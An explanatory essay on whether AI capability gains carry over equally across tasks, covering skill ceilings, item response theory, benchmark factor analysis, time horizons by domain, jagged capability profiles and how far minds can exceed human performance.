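# Do gains in AI capability carry over equally to every task?

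## What would it mean for a capability gain to be the same on every task?

AI systems have become more capable over time, but they have improved more on some tasks than on others. A new model may prove theorems that its predecessor could not and still predict coin tosses no better than a child. How uneven these gains are affects what we should expect from superintelligence, meaning an AI system that far exceeds the best humans, or large groups of them, on nearly all cognitive tasks.

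The same improvement in ability can raise the success rate on one task and leave it unchanged on another. Someone trying to prove a theorem starts with everything the proof requires, including the axioms, definitions and rules of inference. If a proof exists, a better reasoner finds it more often, because they pick more promising lemmas and drop dead ends sooner. Someone calling a fair coin before the throw has nothing to reason from, so even the best reasoner is right only half the time, as is a person who always says "heads".

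### Ability, results and ceilings

Ability is a property of a system, and a result is what the system achieves on one task. A capability gap is a difference in ability between two systems, or between a system and a person. The same gap can produce a large difference in results on one task and none on another.

Much depends on a task's skill ceiling, the best result that any agent could reach with the information and resources given. The ceiling is 50% for calling the coin and 100% for proving a theorem that has a proof, given enough time. Headroom is the distance between the best human result and the ceiling. Coin-calling has no headroom, since people are already at the ceiling. Noughts and crosses has none either, even though it involves no chance, because a careful adult never loses and nobody can do better than draw against another careful adult. A provable theorem that no mathematician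 has managed to prove has as much headroom as a task can have.

In a prediction task, the ceiling depends on how much of the uncertainty about the outcome is reducible, meaning that better reasoning on the same information could remove it. The rest is irreducible, because nobody can predict it from the available information. In poker, a strong player can infer more about an opponent's hand from her bets than a weak player can, but however well they reason, honest players can't know the next card from a well-shuffled deck.

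The words "the same information" matter in these definitions. A camera that films the coin as it leaves the thumb might allow a better call, but that gain would come from measurement. Measurement also has limits. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, a post by the research group AI Impacts, points out that chaos theory can be used to rigorously prove limits on some predictions.

### One step of ability on four tasks

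Designers of school and aptitude tests have a formula that connects ability to results. It comes from item response theory, a branch of psychometrics that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In the simplest version, which *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) applies to language models, a test-taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. A fuller version adds a floor and a ceiling:

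chance of success = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Here c is the chance of success from pure guessing, and d is the chance of success for an arbitrarily strong test-taker. On a multiple-choice question, the natural value of c is one divided by the number of options. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses this value, then extends the curve from single questions to whole benchmark scores. A guessing floor makes less sense where random behaviour earns almost nothing, and *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) gives video games as the example.

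We can apply the formula to four tasks for a system that improves by exactly one unit of ability. The first three tasks have c = 0 and d = 1. The last is nearly random, with c = 0.50 and d = 0.55.

| Task | Difficulty compared with starting ability | Success before | Success after | Share of failures removed | Odds of success multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middling | equal | 50% | 73% | 46% | 2.7 |
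| Easy | 4 units lower | 98.2% | 99.3% | 63% | 2.7 |
| Very hard | 5 units higher | 0.7% | 1.8% | 1% | 2.7 |
| Nearly random | equal | 52.5% | 53.7% | 2% | 1.05 |

Three of the four tasks gain a little over one percentage point, for different reasons. The easy task has almost nothing left to gain. The very hard task has nearly everything left to gain, but the system is still too weak for one step to make much difference. The nearly random task has a low ceiling. The first step alone doesn't distinguish the last two tasks, but later steps do. After four more units of ability, the very hard task has risen to 50%, while the nearly random task has risen only slightly, to just under 55%, and will stay there however much ability increases.

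The unit of ability depends on how the scale is set. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) fitted a curve of this kind to the answers of 114 AI models on 19,164 multiple-choice questions. They note that the data fix the ability scale only up to a shift and a stretch. For example, adding the same constant to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. They set the average model at zero and the standard deviation at one, so "+1" in their work means one standard deviation among those 114 models, and a different set of models would give a different unit.

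Their curve also multiplies the difference between ability and difficulty by a slope, which the four cases above hold at 1. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports that slopes vary roughly tenfold between questions, and a statistical test rejected equal slopes on all eight benchmarks in the study. Equal slopes scored better on seven of the eight under a stricter criterion that heavily penalizes each additional parameter, a result the paper attributes to the penalty. One more unit of ability raises the success rate on a task from 50% to 57% if the slope is 0.3, and from 50% to 95% if the slope is 3.

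An estimated ceiling is also not always a true limit on skill. Land and Bikel used a low d as a clue to mistakes in answer keys. For one question on business etiquette in Japan, the official best answer claims that women are expected to lead meetings there. Stronger models reject this answer more often, so their scores on the question fall as their ability rises. In the formula, this happens when d is below c. With c = 0.5 and d = 0, for example, one more unit of ability lowers the score from 25% to 13%. Land and Bikel allow two other explanations for a low d: the question may have no single best answer, or it may be too hard for even the strongest models tested. Only the last of these leaves room for a better system to score higher. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* found no benchmark on which the version with a fitted ceiling was preferred, which is unsurprising when a model with up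 to 5,000 parameters is fitted to only about 170 response patterns. The four cases are best read as arithmetic about how ceilings work, since measuring where the ceilings lie is much harder.

### The choice of scale

The gain on the easy task is only 1.1 percentage points, but it cuts the failure rate by almost two thirds, from 1.8% to 0.7%. That difference matters when a job requires many such steps in a row. If a job consists of 100 independent easy steps and a single failure ruins it, the weaker system finishes with probability 0.982^100, or about 16%, while the stronger one finishes 51% of the time.

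This result depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. At the opposite extreme, the same 1.8% of jobs might go wrong at every step and the rest at none, because the system either can do the job or can't. The chain would then succeed 98.2% of the time before the improvement and 99.3% after it, and the large gain would vanish. A system that detects and corrects its errors would also do better than 16%. Real work presumably falls between these cases, at a point that differs from job to job.

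The value of an accuracy gain also depends on how the result is used. If a single correct prediction is worth a dollar, raising accuracy from 90% to 99% adds nine cents of expected value, and raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one cent. If a task requires 100 independent steps to all succeed, the same two improvements in per-step accuracy raise the chance of success from practically zero to 37%, and then to 90%. Returns diminish sharply for the single prediction, but the chain of steps benefits more from the second improvement than from the first.

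A reduction in rare errors can matter more than the change in accuracy suggests. The reduction is easier to see in the odds, the ratio of successes to failures, which one unit of ability multiplies by 2.7 on the middling, the easy and the very hard task alike. The formula guarantees this equality whenever c = 0, d = 1 and the slope is 1, so it isn't evidence that ability helps equally on every task. Odds may also make a gain look more useful than it is, since a system whose odds on the very hard task have nearly tripled still fails 98 times in 100.

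The Elo rating, a scale of playing strength best known from chess, expresses odds in different units. A difference of 400 points means an expected score of about 91%, or odds of ten to one, and one unit of ability in the formula corresponds to about 174 points. The scale measures players against each other, not against perfect play. It also mixes skill with luck. In a game so random that the best player in the world beats a novice only 55% of the time, the whole range of human skill fits into 35 points, and a reader who sees only the ratings might conclude that everyone plays about equally well. Ratings also have a ceiling. In the discussion of *Why I'm Sceptical of Foom*, a LessWrong forum post about the idea of a sudden, self-feeding rise in AI ability, one participant argues that a chess engine rated at a million is impossible because superintelligent players would draw every game. Another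 asks how anyone can be confident where the ceiling is. That is a fair question about the ceiling's height, but it doesn't show that there is no ceiling.

A fourth yardstick, now common for AI agents, is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. In the chain of easy steps, a system that is 98.2% accurate per step has an even chance of completing 38 steps in a row, and one that is 99.3% accurate has an even chance of completing 103. If each step takes a person the same time, an accuracy gain of about one percentage point makes the horizon 2.7 times as long. However, the 50% threshold doesn't reflect how much reliability a user needs. At 80% success, the horizons drop to 12 and 33 steps. The yardstick also relies on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are harder for the model,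 which isn't necessarily true. For example, predicting a fair coin toss takes a person only a second, but greater ability doesn't make the prediction more accurate.

"The same gain on every task" has no definite meaning until someone picks a scale. Equal gains in odds are possible in principle, but a large improvement can't be equal in percentage points because the easy task can improve by only 1.8 points.

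The gain on the nearly random task is small on most of these scales, at 1.2 points of accuracy, a 2% reduction in failures, and about 8 Elo points. But it would raise a gambler's profit by nearly half, since at even money a success rate of 52.5% earns five cents per dollar staked and 53.7% earns a little over seven. No choice of scale changes the ceiling, though. Better prediction can raise the success rate to at most 55%, which earns ten cents per dollar.

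### Noise, structure and the cost of prediction

The item-response formula takes ceilings and difficulties as given. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who works on AI alignment, has proposed a description of domains that partly explains them. It uses three quantities: the noise that no reasoning removes (h), the predictable structure (E), and how hard that structure is to extract (C). The letters come from computational mechanics, which studies how large a model must be to predict a process.

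In that field a process is a source that emits one symbol after another, and all three quantities are measured in bits.

- The noise h is the average uncertainty about the next symbol that remains after an observer has seen as much of the past as she likes. Feldman, McTague and Crutchfield (2008), in *The Organization of Intrinsic Computation*, call it the irreducible randomness of the process.
- The structure E is the amount of information that the past shares with the future.
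- For C, put all pasts that lead to the same forecast into one group, called a causal state. C is the average amount of memory needed to record which state the process is in.

Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) proved in *Computational Mechanics* that these states forecast as well as the complete history does, and that no equally good predictor uses less memory.

A fair coin has h = 1 bit per toss. Past tosses don't help predict future ones, so E = 0. Every past leads to the same forecast, so there is only one causal state and C = 0. A pattern that repeats every p symbols has no noise, and both E and C equal the base-2 logarithm of p. That is 1 bit for a light that alternates between on and off, and about 20 bits for a pattern with a period of a million.

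The three quantities are not fully independent. Shalizi and Crutchfield also proved that E can never exceed C, because the past bears on the future only through the current causal state, so past and future cannot share more information than that state contains. A domain with much structure and a low cost is therefore impossible in this theory. C can exceed E, and *Information Accessibility and Cryptic Processes* (2009) studies processes that store more internal structure than an observer's data reveal. That leaves six possible combinations. The examples below are judgements, not measurements, and they use "cost" in Gietelink Oldenziel's broader sense, which includes expertise and effort.

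| Noise h | Structure E | Cost C | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | a light that switches on and off in turn |
| high | low | low | a fair coin |
| low | high | high | the better move in a chess position |
| high | high | high | the next word of an English text |
| low | low | high | a yes-or-no conjecture whose shortest proof is enormous |
| high | low | high | a single fact about the distant past |

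The last row is Gietelink Oldenziel's own example, archaeology, where learning one correct bit about a vanished society may take vast expertise and a lot of digging. He concludes that the ratio of E to C matters most. Where the ratio is low, more intelligence will help little, even if the skill ceiling is high. The gains from more intelligence should be largest where the ratio and C are both high, because weak predictors then miss most of the structure. A high ratio is not enough on its own, since the blinking light has the highest possible ratio and more intelligence does not help predict it. The amount of noise alone is a poor guide to where the gains will be large. Feldman and colleagues plotted structure against randomness for a wide range of model systems and found no universal relation between them.

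How large C is in practice depends on how one counts. *Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel's Shortform*, a running thread of notes on LessWrong, tells a fable in which a fox chases a hare that dodges as unpredictably as it can, and the fox needs the larger brain. The mathematical version is a hidden machine with only two internal states that emits 0s and 1s. A 0 can arise in three different ways, so an observer who sees one cannot tell which state the machine is in, and the best predictor requires infinitely many states. A reader replied that the example is a poor one because the predictor only has to count the 0s since the last 1, and a counter is a very small program. The reply seems right about this machine. Long runs of 0s are rare, so even C, which weights each state by how often it occurs, stays finite. In general, a simple source can still require a more complex predictor, but an infinite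 number of states does not by itself mean that prediction takes many resources.

C counts only memory, so it also leaves out computing time. This matters for the line between the two kinds of uncertainty. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a brief secret seed into a long string of digits. Anyone who has the seed can predict every digit. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that an observer without the seed and with realistic computing power can't distinguish a strong generator's output from true randomness. By the definitions above, the uncertainty about that output is reducible, since unlimited reasoning could try every seed, but for any agent with limited computing time the output is effectively random. The paper proposes a measure, "epiplexity", for the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data.

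Their work also includes an example that supports high expectations for better reasoning. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became superhuman by learning from the rules of its games and from play against itself, without studying any human games. As classical information theory measures it, such simple rules contain almost no information. The structure that AlphaZero found was implicit in rules that every human player already knew, much as a proof is implicit in the axioms.

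E and C describe the perfect predictor, but a real system is somewhere between that and knowing nothing. Its capability gains depend on how much the next increment of complexity improves its predictions, which the description also leaves out. Shalizi and Crutchfield imagined a curve of the best predictors at every level of complexity, which they called the prediction frontier, and left its general shape as an open question. Two domains with identical h, E and C could have quite different frontiers. A crude model might capture nearly everything in one domain, while nothing might work in the other until the model was almost complete.

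People who expect superintelligence to bring large gains nearly everywhere think that most important tasks have ample room for improvement and structure that a better mind could feasibly exploit. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) acknowledges that prediction has real limits but concludes that in practice they hardly restrict what AI could achieve. Those who expect sharp limits think that chance, the steeply rising resources needed for further gains, and the need for things other than intelligence will limit results in much of human affairs, so that even a huge capability gap would yield modest gains outside fields such as chess and mathematics.

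## Do AI systems improve on all kinds of task together?

The item-response formula sums up a system's ability in one number, which may not be enough. AlphaZero could beat anyone at chess but couldn't write a sentence. Language models have more even abilities, and a model that does better than others on science questions usually does better at programming and mathematics too.

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects AI models' scores on standard tests, known as benchmarks, ranked the models on each benchmark and compared the rankings. The median correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was typically 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for two in different categories. A model's rank in mathematics therefore predicts its rank in coding almost as well as its rank on another coding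 test would.

### How many scores shrink to one dimension

The usual tool for finding a common dimension is principal component analysis, which works like this:

1. Put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. Rescale every column so that its average is zero and its standard deviation is one. A benchmark on which models range from 10% to 90% then counts as much as one on which they range from 60% to 70%.
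3. Find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, with the squares of the weights adding up to one. This sum is the first principal component. If the weights all come out positive and similar, it is close to a plain average.
4. Divide the variance of this sum by the total variance in the table. The result is the share of variance that the component explains. Repeating the search on what remains gives the next component.

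If every pair of K benchmarks has the same correlation r, the first component's share of the variance is (1 + (K − 1)r) / K. With five benchmarks, that share is 20% if they are unrelated and 77% if every pair correlates at 0.71. Even random data produces a first component, so analysts run the same procedure on random tables and keep only the components that are larger than the random ones. Factor analysis, a related method, separates out the variation unique to each benchmark and finds dimensions in the variation the benchmarks share.

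Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, ran a factor analysis on the scores of 156 language models on ten benchmarks. Only one factor passed the comparison with random data, and it accounted for 75% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, had earlier found a general factor that accounted for 66% of the variance across 12 tests and 591 models. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), the first component explained nearly 80% of the variation among base models, which are trained to predict text but not further trained to follow instructions. By comparison, the first component of a set of human intelligence tests typically explains only 40% to 60%, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall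 of G in AGI* (2026).

Burnell and colleagues found three factors rather than one in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023). They interpreted these as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, which explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance. Part of the disagreement with single-factor results may come from rotation, which factor analysts often use to make factors easier to interpret. Rotation spreads the shared variance more evenly across the factors, so a first factor that explains 33% isn't directly comparable with a first component that explains 80%.

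A more serious worry is that later language models are better than early ones at most tasks, which would produce a common factor even if the abilities were unrelated. In the same way, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children because older children have bigger feet and know more words.

Krakauer tested this on 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition problems), HumanEval (short programs) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). The first component explained 90% of the variance. It still explained 77% after he subtracted from each score the value that a straight-line trend predicted for the model's release date. So a model that beats the trend for its release date on one benchmark tends to beat it on the others. The correction doesn't establish why, and the company behind such a model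 may have spent more than its rivals on every subject that year.

### One ability or many

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks at the variation in benchmark scores that remains after accounting for the general dimension. It uses benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and estimates missing scores from similar models. The first component explains about half the variance, with positive weights on the benchmarks that dominate it. The second component is barely larger than random data would produce. It gives positive weight to agentic tasks, in which a model operates a computer or a simulated office over many steps, and negative weight to vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that rank highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

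The essay offers two possible explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers improve them all because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, but the distinction matters greatly for superintelligence, because only in the deep world would a system that became superhuman at mathematics become a better negotiator without anyone working on negotiation.

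Epoch AI counts the Claude component as weak evidence for the contingent world, in which abilities don't automatically improve together, because Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI gives more weight to developers' heavy investment in specialised training data, which they would have less reason to make if every ability improved along with the rest. Even that isn't conclusive, since specialised training might still carry over well to other tasks.

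Krakauer also removed the first component, the general dimension, from his five benchmarks and found that the remaining correlations averaged −0.24. Most of this negative correlation is a result of the arithmetic, not evidence of a trade-off between abilities. If five benchmarks correlate equally and carry equal weight, removing the first component forces every remaining correlation to −0.25, whatever the models are like. The pairs that depart from that value are more informative. MATH and GPQA Diamond stay positively correlated at 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53, while GSM8K and GPQA Diamond fall to −0.80. This suggests a modest division between solving hard problems and executing routine steps.

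He also argues that the common factor has weakened since reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, were introduced. On four benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 92% among eight models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among four models released after September 2024. Four models are too few to establish a trend.

### Rising together by unequal amounts

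A common factor shows that abilities rise together, but not that they rise by equal amounts, because the rescaling in step 2 removes the differences in amount. If every new model gained one point on one benchmark and ten points on another, the two would correlate perfectly and a single component would explain all the variation in scores. Krakauer's data come fairly close to this. Scores rose by about 9 points a year on MMLU and 34 on MATH, although both benchmarks contribute almost equally to the first component.

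The method also misses tasks on which models don't differ. If all models score 100% on a benchmark, or all score zero, there is no variance to explain, and a test of predicting coin flips would add only noise. So even if the benchmarks people choose to run share a strong general factor, there could still be many tasks on which greater ability makes no difference.

The Epoch Capabilities Index shows how gains can be unequal across benchmarks even when a single scale measures capability. Epoch AI builds the index from 41 benchmarks. Few models have been tested on all of them, so the method works out the relative difficulty of two benchmarks from the models tested on both, and a model gets a higher index value for doing well on harder benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI also fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark that converts an index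 value back into an expected score. The slopes of these curves differ, as they do between single questions, so the same rise in the index adds many points on one benchmark and only a few on another.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 isn't necessarily the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. Measuring how far apart two abilities are requires a unit that doesn't come from the test itself, and the most popular candidate is working time.

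### Time horizons in different domains

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, has made the time horizon the best-known measure of AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates each agent's horizon by fitting a curve to its results on tasks that skilled professionals have also attempted. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR (2026) found that the horizon on these tasks doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, with faster growth towards the end.

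In 2025 Thomas Kwa of METR began comparing this trend with those in other domains, using benchmarks for which he could estimate how long the tasks take people. In his preliminary estimates, the software horizon was about an hour and a half. The horizons for competition mathematics (AIME), science questions (GPQA), questions about videos (Video-MME) and Tesla's self-driving system were of roughly the same order of magnitude. But the horizon for computer use was about 100 times shorter on OSWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates ordinary desktop programs through the screen.

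The growth rates differed too. The mathematics horizon grew about 50-fold in a year, doubling roughly every two months, while Tesla's grew sixfold in three years, doubling about every 14 months. These numbers were rough. A unit-conversion error at first made the video horizon 60 times too long, and better data later moved mathematics closer to the other domains.

The finished comparison found that time horizons differed less across domains in how fast they grew than in how long they were. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) reports that horizons in the weak domain were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software and reasoning but grew at similar rates. METR also describes similar exponential trends at different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

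If the ratio between two domains' horizons stays constant, the weaker domain follows the stronger one after a delay. When both horizons double every seven months, a domain with a horizon 40 to 100 times shorter reaches any given level three to four years later. When both double every four months, the delay is about two years. Under this assumption, progress carries over to the weaker domain in proportion, but the gap never closes by itself, and comparing the two domains on the same day will always show a large difference.

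AI systems have recently improved very quickly in at least one technical domain, cybersecurity. In November 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that models' horizons on cybersecurity tasks were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it estimated that they had doubled every 4.7 months since reasoning models appeared in late 2024, measured at an 80% success rate. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, have since done significantly better than that trend predicted. AISI describes its set of tasks as narrow, and cybersecurity is too similar to software engineering for these results to be much evidence about office work.

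METR's suite has become too easy to measure the strongest models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable. Comparisons over time also need some care, because METR switched to a larger set of tasks in January 2026 without retesting models from before 2023, and in March it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its estimates.

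### What a time horizon hides

Working time is an easy unit to understand, but it measures how hard tasks are for people, not for AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that a tenfold increase in human time always adds the same difficulty. They found that difficulty for the AI systems hardly changes between tasks of two minutes and tasks of half an hour, and then rises steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Similarly, a 40-fold gap in time horizon between two domains may be easy or hard to close, depending on the task lengths it spans.

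Horizons also depend on the success rate required. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* notes that they are several times shorter at 80% success than at 50%. The gap is wider when task length predicts failure less strongly. In *Think Fast* (2026), doubling the time a task takes a human multiplied the odds of failure by about 2.8, the median across models and benchmarks. Moving from 50% to 80% success means cutting the odds of failure to a quarter, which at this rate requires a task about 2.5 times shorter. If the multiplier were only 1.2, the task would have to be nearly 200 times shorter. On some benchmarks length has almost no bearing on success, so a horizon in minutes mostly reflects noise.

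*Think Fast* also suggests that progress depends on what models are allowed to do while they work. It tested models without letting them write out their reasoning, and their horizons doubled every 373 days. The horizons of METR's agents, which had tools and time to reason, doubled every 182 days. Over two years, horizons would grow about fourfold at the first rate and sixteenfold at the second. *Think Fast* also used tasks from a broader mix of domains, so reasoning and tools can't account for the whole difference.

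Performance is uneven even among software tasks of similar length. METR gives the example of an agent built on GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate here is mostly an average over tasks the agent can do and tasks it can't.

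METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They come with clear instructions, and a program can usually score the result. The people whose work set the human times had no background knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours. A colleague who already knew the code might need much less time. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of running an automatic check.

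### Why the profile is jagged

Researchers use the word jaggedness for this uneven profile, in which AI systems perform far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. One explanation is that some answers are easier to check. Developers now train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever led to successful ones. This requires a way to tell which attempts succeeded. A proof checker or a set of software tests can check millions of attempts at little cost, but nobody has an equivalent for judging business plans. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* quotes AI researcher Jason Wei's "verifier's rule", that the ease of training an AI system on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is.

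This fits the rapid progress in mathematics, coding and cybersecurity, but it fits computer use less well. A program can check whether an agent has changed the right setting or saved the right file, yet computer use was the weakest domain in the 2025 comparison. The tasks were also short. Epoch AI noted in an article on time horizons that people complete about 73% of OSWorld's tasks, with a median time of about 112 seconds, while the best systems at the time completed a little over 40%. Newer models score higher, but the earlier result shows that an automatic check isn't enough for fast progress.

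Another explanation is that AI systems have more data to practice on for some tasks than for others. The internet contains enormous amounts of finished code and worked mathematics, but few complete records of someone running a department. Tesla's self-driving system doesn't fit this explanation well, because its cars record a great deal of driving, yet it improved the slowest in Kwa's preliminary figures. But one company's system isn't a good measure of a whole field, and Tesla is arguably not the leader in self-driving.

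Computer use and driving also both depend on vision. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models, mostly from 2025, three neuropsychological tests. In one, the test-taker opens boxes to find hidden tokens and tries not to reopen a box without reason. People found it hard to remember which boxes they had opened, but scored 0.98 out of 1 when they had a written history of their moves. The models had the full history from the start, yet several scored near zero on the hard version with images. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when text accompanied the image. The text contained no new information, so GPT-5's difficulty must have been with the image itself.

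The same study compared what people and models find difficult across its tests. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched the human pattern about as closely as people matched each other. For the other eight models, the relation was close to zero or negative, so the tests people found hard were not generally harder for the model and in some cases tended to be easier. The human sample was only 11 people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but this kind of mismatch is familiar. Most people solve simple visual puzzles almost perfectly and do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models have shown the reverse. Because no single ranking of difficulty fits both people and models, some of the jaggedness in AI capability comes from judging tasks by how hard people find them.

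Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes the difference with two terms from psychology. Crystallised intelligence is accumulated knowledge and practised skill, and fluid intelligence is the ability to work out something new. He thinks current models are high in crystallised intelligence and lower in fluid intelligence. In people the two go together because time and memory are limited, so someone who knows a great deal has usually learned quickly. A model can train on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so its high exam score is weaker evidence than a person's that it will handle a new problem well. Ilić and Gignac reached a similar view of their general factor and preferred to call it achievement.

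### Whether the weak areas catch up

Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, finds it plausible that AI progress will become extremely uneven. For several years in the late 2020s or early 2030s, AI systems might be vastly superhuman in formal domains such as mathematics but still worse than people at most white-collar jobs, while the world economy grows by less than about 10% a year. His scenario deliberately leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up AI research. About a year later, he wrote that he had, if anything, underestimated the pace in mathematics. This supports his prediction about formal domains but leaves open how long office work will lag.

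Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that the lag will last even if AI systems take over AI research completely. His title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. He thinks models become good at the tasks they are trained on. As evidence he cites Mechanize, a company that sells training environments and describes an engineer spending a week on each one to fix a single observed failure. Reed also argues that most jobs have no equivalent of the internet's store of code. Code is what a programmer produces, whereas the text available for most jobs describes the work or gives advice about it. He compares training on such text to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

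Reed argues that even if future systems learn from far fewer examples, this won't help where there are no relevant examples at all. He doesn't expect simulation to fill the gap, because automated researchers would have to judge success at tasks they don't yet understand. Even in coding, he notes, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test built from real software problems. He adds that some information, such as what customers will buy, doesn't exist until people make their choices. On this view, broad superintelligence can't arrive until companies have used AI throughout the economy and collected the results.

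Reed calls part of this a guess and warns readers about his bombastic tone. His weakest claim is that training on one task helps little with others, which he infers largely from AI companies not having demonstrated otherwise. His argument about missing data is stronger, but it also applies to people. A new manager has no record of ten thousand previous companies to practise on, and learns the job through general ability and a few months of doing it. A system that learned as efficiently as she does would still need access to the workplace, but it wouldn't need a huge archive first. Its developer could also give what one copy learned to all the others.

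Greenblatt expects automated research to produce systems of roughly this kind. He thinks AI will probably be able to do all AI research and development within about five and a half years, and that it will exceed people at everything, including fluid intelligence, between three months and four years after that. He bases this partly on extrapolating from current progress and partly on expecting that very large numbers of automated researchers, each at least as good as the best human ones, would work out how to do it. He also expects these systems' mix of abilities to remain unlike a person's, with extremely superhuman results in most domains by the time their general learning ability matches ours.

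One critic found this circular: if the automated researchers lack fluid intelligence, it is unclear how they could invent it. Greenblatt replied that much AI research resembles the work that researchers already do, and that systems with only moderate fluid intelligence could probably carry it far enough. Reed objects instead that an isolated laboratory can't tell a good learning method from a bad one without varied real problems to test them on. Laboratories do have games, software and scientific data for testing, but nobody knows whether a method that learns quickly from those will also learn quickly in a sales office or a ministry.

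Epoch AI has suggested a way to get evidence on this: find an unusual benchmark that the models haven't trained on and see whether scores on it track general capability. If they do, that would support both the deep explanation and Greenblatt's expectation of a fairly short lag. Choosing the benchmark is difficult because outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, and the tests that become famous tend to be the ones on which the best models do badly.

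## How far above the best humans can a system go, and what does each step cost?

Once an AI system matches the best people at a task, the task's headroom limits how much more it can improve. For most tasks nobody can measure that headroom, so the case for expecting it to be large starts from human brains.

### The case for ample headroom

In the essay *My Childhood Role Model*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of superintelligence, argues that the village idiot and Einstein, who seem to mark the two ends of intelligence in everyday life, are very close together on a scale that also includes mice, chimpanzees and all possible minds. Their brains have the same parts and differ only by minor adjustments, yet Einstein revised physics and the village idiot could not have followed his work. If such small changes in design make so much difference, larger ones might make far more.

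Yudkowsky adds that evolution shaped the brain for hunting and for arguing over the meat, not for science. A person needs full concentration and trillions of synapses to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argues that people began to build a technological civilisation roughly as soon as they were clever enough. This suggests that they are close to the minimum intelligence the job requires, and nothing indicates that evolution stopped at a maximum.

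This makes it unlikely that human brains are the best possible minds. But a better mind wouldn't necessarily get much better results on a given task, because the task itself limits how good the results can be. For example, Einstein could not have predicted a fair coin toss any better than anyone else.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw Yudkowsky's diagram in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be far to the right. The two men may have had different axes in mind. Yudkowsky was comparing brain designs, and Einstein's brain surely differs little in design from most people's. Hofstadter has a point if the axis is achievement in physics, since most people have achieved nothing in that field.

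### How wide the human range is

The time machines have taken to cross the human range suggests that it isn't tiny in every sense. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) points out that in many fields computers took decades to get from mediocre human performance to the level of a genius. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), chess programs reached beginner level almost as soon as they could play at all, then took about 49 years to pass the best humans. AI Impacts gives shorter times of a little over 30 years for Go, about 20 for the video game StarCraft, and only three for ImageNet, a test of sorting photographs, where the range runs from an untrained person to a trained one.

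Slate Star Codex, crediting Katja Grace of AI Impacts, suggests that mutational load could explain how near-identical brains produce very different results. Everyone carries many slightly harmful mutations, and some people carry more than others. A machine with a few damaged parts can do much worse than an intact one of the same design. On this account, the gap between ordinary people and geniuses reflects damage to one design, so it is very little evidence about better designs. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* says the range looks large compared with the space below it, but similarly cautions that we would expect large variation whether or not brains are hard to improve.

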